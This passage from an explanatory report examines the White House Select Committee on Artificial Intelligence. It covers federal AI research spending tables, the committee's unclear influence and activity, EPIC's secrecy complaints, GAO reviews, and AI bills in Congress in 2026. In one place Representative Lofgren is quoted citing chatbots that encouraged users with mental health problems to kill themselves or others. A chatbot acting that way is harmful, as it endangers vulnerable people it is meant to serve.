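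There appears to be no public total for the AI funding Congress enacted in 2026. According to the report, its 2026 figures may differ from final spending once full-year appropriations are in place. Even then, agencies may spend less than Congress intends. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that House members asked Michael Kratsios in July 2026 about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and about large gaps between planned spending and actual allocations. Kratsios said he did not know the details.

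### Spending since the committee began

Agencies first collected AI spending figures for the 2020 budget request, so there is no good baseline from before the committee's creation. The chart in the 2024 progress report starts in 2018 but shows only core AI spending for that year. The table gives earlier figures in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI in other areas | Total | Coverage |
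|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 request | Not separated here | Not separated here | 973.5 | Civilian agencies |
| 2021 request | 912.0 | 590.5 | 1,502.5 | Civilian agencies |
| 2022 actual | 1,838.6 | 1,075.5 | 2,914.1 | Adds unclassified defense research |
| 2023 actual | 1,914.2 | 1,207.7 | 3,121.9 | Same |
| 2025 request | 1,954.5 | 1,361.6 | 3,316.1 | Same |

Much of the total's apparent tripling in five years comes from a change in who reports. The 2023 budget report was the first to include all unclassified Department of Defense programs, and Federal Budget IQ pointed out that this made comparisons between years difficult. The request for all computing research rose from $7.8 billion to $9.6 billion in that report, according to NITRD. GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*, an analysis for government contractors, attributes the rise mainly to the Pentagon starting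 to report its AI research.

Kratsios had put the Pentagon's AI investments at nearly $1 billion in 2019. Based on that rough figure, defense could account for most of the $1.4 billion difference between the 2021 request and actual spending in 2022. NITRD's web pages still describe the later totals as "nondefense", although the accompanying list of agencies includes several defense offices.

NITRD first reported about $3.0 billion for 2024, including supplemental money, but the May 2026 report puts it at $3.9 billion, about 30 percent higher. The equivalent revision for 2023 was only 7 percent. In data management, NIH alone now reports $535.2 million of AI work for 2024, more than the $466.5 million first reported for all agencies combined. Agencies probably began to count more of their existing research as AI. If so, the 2026 request also uses the broader count, and the real drop from the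 2025 request is larger than 15 percent.

Only a few of the yearly AI spending figures can safely be compared. Civilian agencies requested 54 percent more for AI in 2021 than in 2020, according to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, and actual spending across all reporting agencies rose 7 percent from 2022 to 2023.

Spending figures for the network of AI research institutes, which the Initiative Act singles out, have become harder to find. In 2023, agencies spent $118.5 million on the NSF-led institutes, and they requested $72.3 million for 2025. The May 2026 report gives no amount and refers readers to an NSF web page.

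### Whether the committee moved the money

The increase in the 2021 budget request is the most promising evidence of the committee's influence. It followed Executive Order 13859, under which the co-chairs helped decide which agencies had to comply. But the order applied to those agencies directly, and OMB prepared the request for the president who had signed the order, so the request would probably have favored AI even if the committee had never met.

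Outside events also affected spending. AI became a much larger field in these years, and agencies that fund research by choosing among proposals spend more on a subject when more researchers apply to study it. The Council assumes this in its explanation of the 2026 figures. Once the White House had made AI a priority, agencies also had a reason to label borderline projects as AI, which would raise the total without any new research.

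The same caution applies to the 2026 request. NIH's share of the reduction follows a cut of about 41 percent in its computing research as a whole, which can't fairly be blamed on the committee. NSF's protection of core AI looks like a deliberate choice, but the tables do not show who made it. Connecting the committee to a change in spending would require evidence such as a budget memo in which an agency explains that it moved money because of a committee recommendation. The published budget reports contain no such evidence.

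### Signs of activity in 2025 and 2026

The July 2024 progress report appears to contain the most recent public list of the committee's leaders. Prabhakar and the three co-chairs on that list all served under President Biden, and no list from the second Trump administration has been found.

The May 2026 budget report does not mention the Select Committee or the MLAI Subcommittee. It comes from the NITRD Subcommittee, and the only individuals it lists are Kratsios, as chair of the NSTC, and the council's executive director. The report also serves as the annual AI spending report that the Initiative Act requires from the Interagency Committee. The Act sets a deadline of 90 days after the President's budget request, which was sent on 2 May 2025, so the report was about nine months late. At least one of the Interagency Committee's duties is therefore being carried out, but the report does not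 show whether the Select Committee was involved.

The White House website is no more informative. Under Biden, it had a page for the committee, now archived as *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. As of August 2026, the site's *National Science and Technology Council* page lists AI first among the council's priorities but does not list any of its committees.

None of this proves that anyone abolished the committee. A page that names no committees isn't evidence about any particular one, and there is less reason to list the Select Committee in a budget report than in a strategic plan. The Initiative Act also still requires an Interagency Committee. If OSTP had closed the Select Committee, it would have had to give that role to another body, and there is no public sign of such a transfer. The committee could be meeting privately, or it could exist formally but be inactive.

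Two newer initiatives are easy to confuse with the committee's work. The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025, promotes the use of AI in scientific research. In July 2026 Kratsios told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science, drawing on NSF, NASA and other agencies. Kovac writes that the money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities, but does not say which body coordinates the spending.

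The $5 billion covers the use of AI in science, while the NITRD totals cover research on AI, though some projects could belong to both. Because the $5 billion comes from existing agencies, adding it to the 2026 request could count the same dollars twice.

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has a different job. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, and its members include the Vice President and the secretaries of defense and the treasury. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that it has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and determine the federal government's responsibilities. None of the members he named runs a research agency, and the assignment he described does not include planning federal research.

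## What auditors, advisers and critics have found

No independent evaluation of the Select Committee's effect on federal research appears to exist. The most direct outside criticism of the committee came in its first months and was about its openness. Later reviews covered federal AI policy as a whole.

### The complaint about secrecy

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objected to a committee made up only of officials. On 4 July 2018, EPIC and the American Association for the Advancement of Science led a petition to OSTP from six organizations and more than 80 individuals, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Groups Not Happy With White House AI Summit, Want RFI*. The petitioners asked OSTP to invite public comments on AI policy, and suggested questions about the harms AI might cause, whether existing law was adequate, and how companies and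 agencies could be more open about using it.

EPIC made its case at greater length that August, in a statement to the senators considering Kelvin Droegemeier's nomination to lead OSTP. EPIC (2018) pointed out that the May summit was closed to the public and that its official summary did not contain the words "accountability", "transparency", "ethics" or "fairness". The committee's charter named only the "private sector" as a source of outside advice. EPIC argued that without broader channels for advice, the committee would "fail to understand and mitigate the risks of AI deployment".

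How serious this is depends on the committee's purpose. If its job was to help agencies plan research, closed meetings of officials are normal, and the risks of deployed AI were mostly someone else's responsibility. But the charter also tells the committee to address "significant national and international policy matters", wording that EPIC relied on, and the public has a stronger claim to be heard by a body that makes policy.

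In June 2018, EPIC also asked NSF for all records of the committee's creation, arguing that the public did not know what had prompted the committee, which private groups would advise it or what issues it would take up. By August, EPIC had obtained emails between NSF and OSTP. EPIC (2018) highlighted one in which Michael Kratsios described the summit as "well received by industry and academia" and did not mention the absence of the public. This is slim evidence, since an email can leave out a great deal, and EPIC's announcement did not answer any of the three questions it had raised.

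The same announcement called the committee's first meeting secret, which is an overstatement. Attendance was by White House invitation only, according to LexBlog's *National Science Foundation Seeks Comments on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), but the White House published an account of the meeting afterwards. EPIC's own web page, *White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes that account.

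The best reply to EPIC is that officials did invite the public to comment on the strategic plan, in September 2018, less than three months after the petition. The charter also already allowed ad hoc outside advice. EPIC presented the invitation as a success for its petition. It may have been, but OSTP had also asked for comments in 2016, before the first plan, and officials might have done so again without the petition. EPIC had cited the 2016 request in the petition, in a passage quoted by ACM SIGAI, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery.

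The invitation was also narrower than the petitioners wanted, because it covered a research plan and not national AI policy. Its clearest result was the new strategy on partnerships. EPIC had asked for the plan to include the Universal Guidelines for AI, a set of 12 principles it promoted. EPIC's summary of the finished plan mentions fairness and transparency as common themes in the public comments, but does not report that the committee adopted the guidelines.

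The complaint continued after a second round of comments in 2022. In March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, the outside panel that the Initiative Act created. The center noted that it had written five months earlier about the need for public participation in national AI strategy (CAIDP, 2023).

EPIC had more success with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 with members from outside government, including people from Google and Microsoft. According to EPIC, the commission held more than 200 closed meetings. EPIC sued in 2019, and Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission had to release records and, later, that it had to follow the federal law on advisory committees. The commission held its first public meeting in July 2020. The advisory committee law generally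 does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, so EPIC could not have used it to open the Select Committee's meetings.

### Formal reviews

In September 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of federal AI requirements. Its auditors read five laws, six executive orders and three OMB guidance documents, interviewed officials, and counted 94 current requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it. *Artificial Intelligence* also describes ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work, including the Select Committee, the MLAI Subcommittee and the AI working group.

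GAO set out who was supposed to do what, but did not grade any of the ten. It did not examine whether the Select Committee had met its duties or whether agencies had changed their research because of it. OSTP and OMB, the two offices that could have explained the most about this, declined to meet with the auditors, although OSTP sent written comments.

The review is still useful, because it fills some gaps in the public record:

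- GAO's description of the co-chairs follows the Initiative Act's rule, so the committee's terms had changed since 2018.
- The committee's responsibilities now include finding ways to work with "civil society" and international allies, as well as universities and industry. On paper, this goes some way to meeting EPIC's objection about sources of advice.
- GAO wrote that the National AI Initiative Office supports the Select Committee. By law the office supports the Interagency Committee, which is further evidence that the two are the same body.

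GAO also described the committee in the present tense eight months into President Trump's second term. The wording does not show that the committee was still meeting, because the auditors worked from laws, charters, agency documents and websites as well as interviews.

Of the requirements that GAO lists for OSTP, only one is assigned to the Select Committee by name. It requires the committee to give technical advice to the National Council for the American Worker. OSTP told the auditors that this council no longer exists, but the requirement remains on the list because the 2019 executive order that imposed it is still in effect.

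GAO has been more critical of how agencies use AI. In December 2023 it reported that agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and that some of the lists were incomplete or inaccurate. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them. Auditors could apply the same method to the Select Committee by comparing each duty in the Act with what the committee delivered. The 2023 report did not do this because it covered how agencies manage AI internally, not the coordination of research.

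The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee comes closest to having a legal duty to evaluate the Select Committee's work. The law, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, lists 13 subjects on which it is to advise. The advisory committee must consider whether the strategic plan is helping to maintain American leadership, whether funding is well balanced, how well the Initiative is managed and coordinated, and whether the Initiative adequately addresses safety and ethics. It must also review progress against the plan's metrics.

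Congress set the deadlines for that last task in the wrong order. The panel's first report was due on 1 January 2022, a year before the plan that was to contain the metrics. Both were late. GAO dates the panel's establishment to April 2022, and in March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy was still writing to it about an upcoming report to the President. The strategic plan came out that May. The panel could use the metrics in later reports, but only to describe trends, because the metrics have no targets.

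The National Security Commission had a broader task. Its mandate was to recommend ways to advance AI for "the national security and defense needs of the United States", according to The Black Vault's repost of the *Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The March 2021 report proposes a national strategy and is not an audit of the Select Committee. It has 16 chapters of conclusions and recommendations, along with detailed "Blueprints for Action".

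The commission's influence on legislation is easier to trace than the Select Committee's influence on research, because readers can compare the commission's recommendations with the text of a law. The published budget reports don't allow a similar comparison for the Select Committee's advice. EPIC wrote in May 2021 that much of a Senate technology bill followed the commission's recommendations. One part of that bill, the Advancing American AI Act, became law in December 2022 and requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses.

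### Arguments about the strategic plan

People who comment on a strategic plan usually argue for what they want in the next one. Their comments are evidence of disagreement over priorities but do not measure what the plan achieved.

Castro (2019), in *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI*, welcomed the 2019 plan on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He predicted that it would keep federal research focused on advances that matter to the economy, society and national security. He made this prediction when the plan came out, before anyone could know whether agencies would follow it.

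Public interest has grown since then. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* lists 333 responses to the 2025 request for comments, excluding duplicates and irrelevant submissions. That is about five times as many as in 2022.

One of the 333 came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation. Its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* argued that the 2023 plan covers the right subjects but focuses mainly on preventing harm. The plan seemed to assume that benefits would follow once researchers had dealt with the risks. ITIF disagreed, because a safe system may still be hard to use, too expensive to run widely or never adopted where people need it. It wanted the government to revise all nine strategies around "unlocking AI".

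The plan's wording gives this reading some support, but ITIF judged the plan by its tone. The plan attached no money or metric to safety research, so its emphasis on risk may have had little effect on what agencies funded.

ITIF's more specific proposals also overlap with safety research. It asked for studies of which design choices make an AI system reliable, fair or secure in practice. Its example was a tool the Veterans Health Administration was testing to give health information to patients with diabetes. Researchers know many ways to make such a tool more accurate, such as better document retrieval or warnings when the system is uncertain, but little research shows which of them matter most. A safety researcher could ask for the same study, so the disagreement is partly about the purpose of the work rather than which work to fund.

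The third proposal was for research on better ways to collect data and on synthetic data, which AI models generate. ITIF argued that the plan treats data as something that already exists and only needs to be shared, when much of the data in fields such as education and public health has never been collected. Synthetic data tends to leave out rare cases and can pass on a model's errors, and a model trained only on such data can get much worse, so ITIF asked for research on how to mix it safely with real data.

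Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made nearly the opposite criticism in January 2026. She said that the administration's AI Action Plan (not the strategic plan) "only minimally addresses the risks of AI", and cited chatbots that had encouraged users with mental health problems to kill themselves or others (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

ITIF also observed that the strategic plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration". This is truer of the plan's text than of its headings. It also complicates any claim about the committee's influence, because an agency that follows the plan may simply be following the President's priorities.

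### Congress in 2026

Lofgren was speaking on 14 January 2026 at the House Research and Technology Subcommittee's hearing on the Action Plan. Members also planned to use the hearing in renewing the Initiative Act, so it was a chance to ask how well federal coordination was working. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee had listed a question about how OSTP was coordinating with agencies on the AI Action Plan, but not on the strategic plan.

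Kratsios said in his opening testimony that he and his team were coordinating the Action Plan across the government. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the 2026 budget cut NIST's funding by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory program. Lima-Strong picked out five key moments from the hearing, on subjects such as state AI laws, foreign regulation and Elon Musk's Grok chatbot, but none was about the Initiative Act or the Select Committee.

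Several bills followed. The most relevant is the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). Democrat Ted Lieu introduced it on 27 April as H.R. 8516, with one Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026* (2026). It would amend the Initiative Act to give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. The center could coordinate federal research on AI reliability, security and safety, and would have to report its "goals, priorities, and metrics" to Congress every year. The bill would authorize $10 million for the center in 2027.

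Lieu's bill would therefore give a named agency a role in coordinating safety research, which no edition of the strategic plan has done. It could also take some of that work away from the Interagency Committee. The bill would require the center's director to coordinate with OSTP, NSF and the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, but it does not list the Interagency Committee. None of the bill's section headings mentions the committee or its strategic plan.

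One section of the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* covers interagency coordination and a program for AI testbeds, another area where the strategic plan already sets priorities.

Other proposals were mainly about regulation. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would write existing federal programs into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By late July, a separate House bill had taken up part of the draft and proposed audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced AI (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

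The House Science Committee made more progress on research. On 25 June it unanimously approved Obernolte's own bill to put the standards center into law, but postponed possible changes to the center's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman listed all ten AI bills in the package in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

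One of the ten bills, the CREATE AI Act, would formally establish the National AI Research Resource, which NSF has run as a pilot since 2024. That could make the strategic plan's metrics for the resource more useful. But judging by their titles, none of the ten would renew the Initiative Act or change the Interagency Committee.
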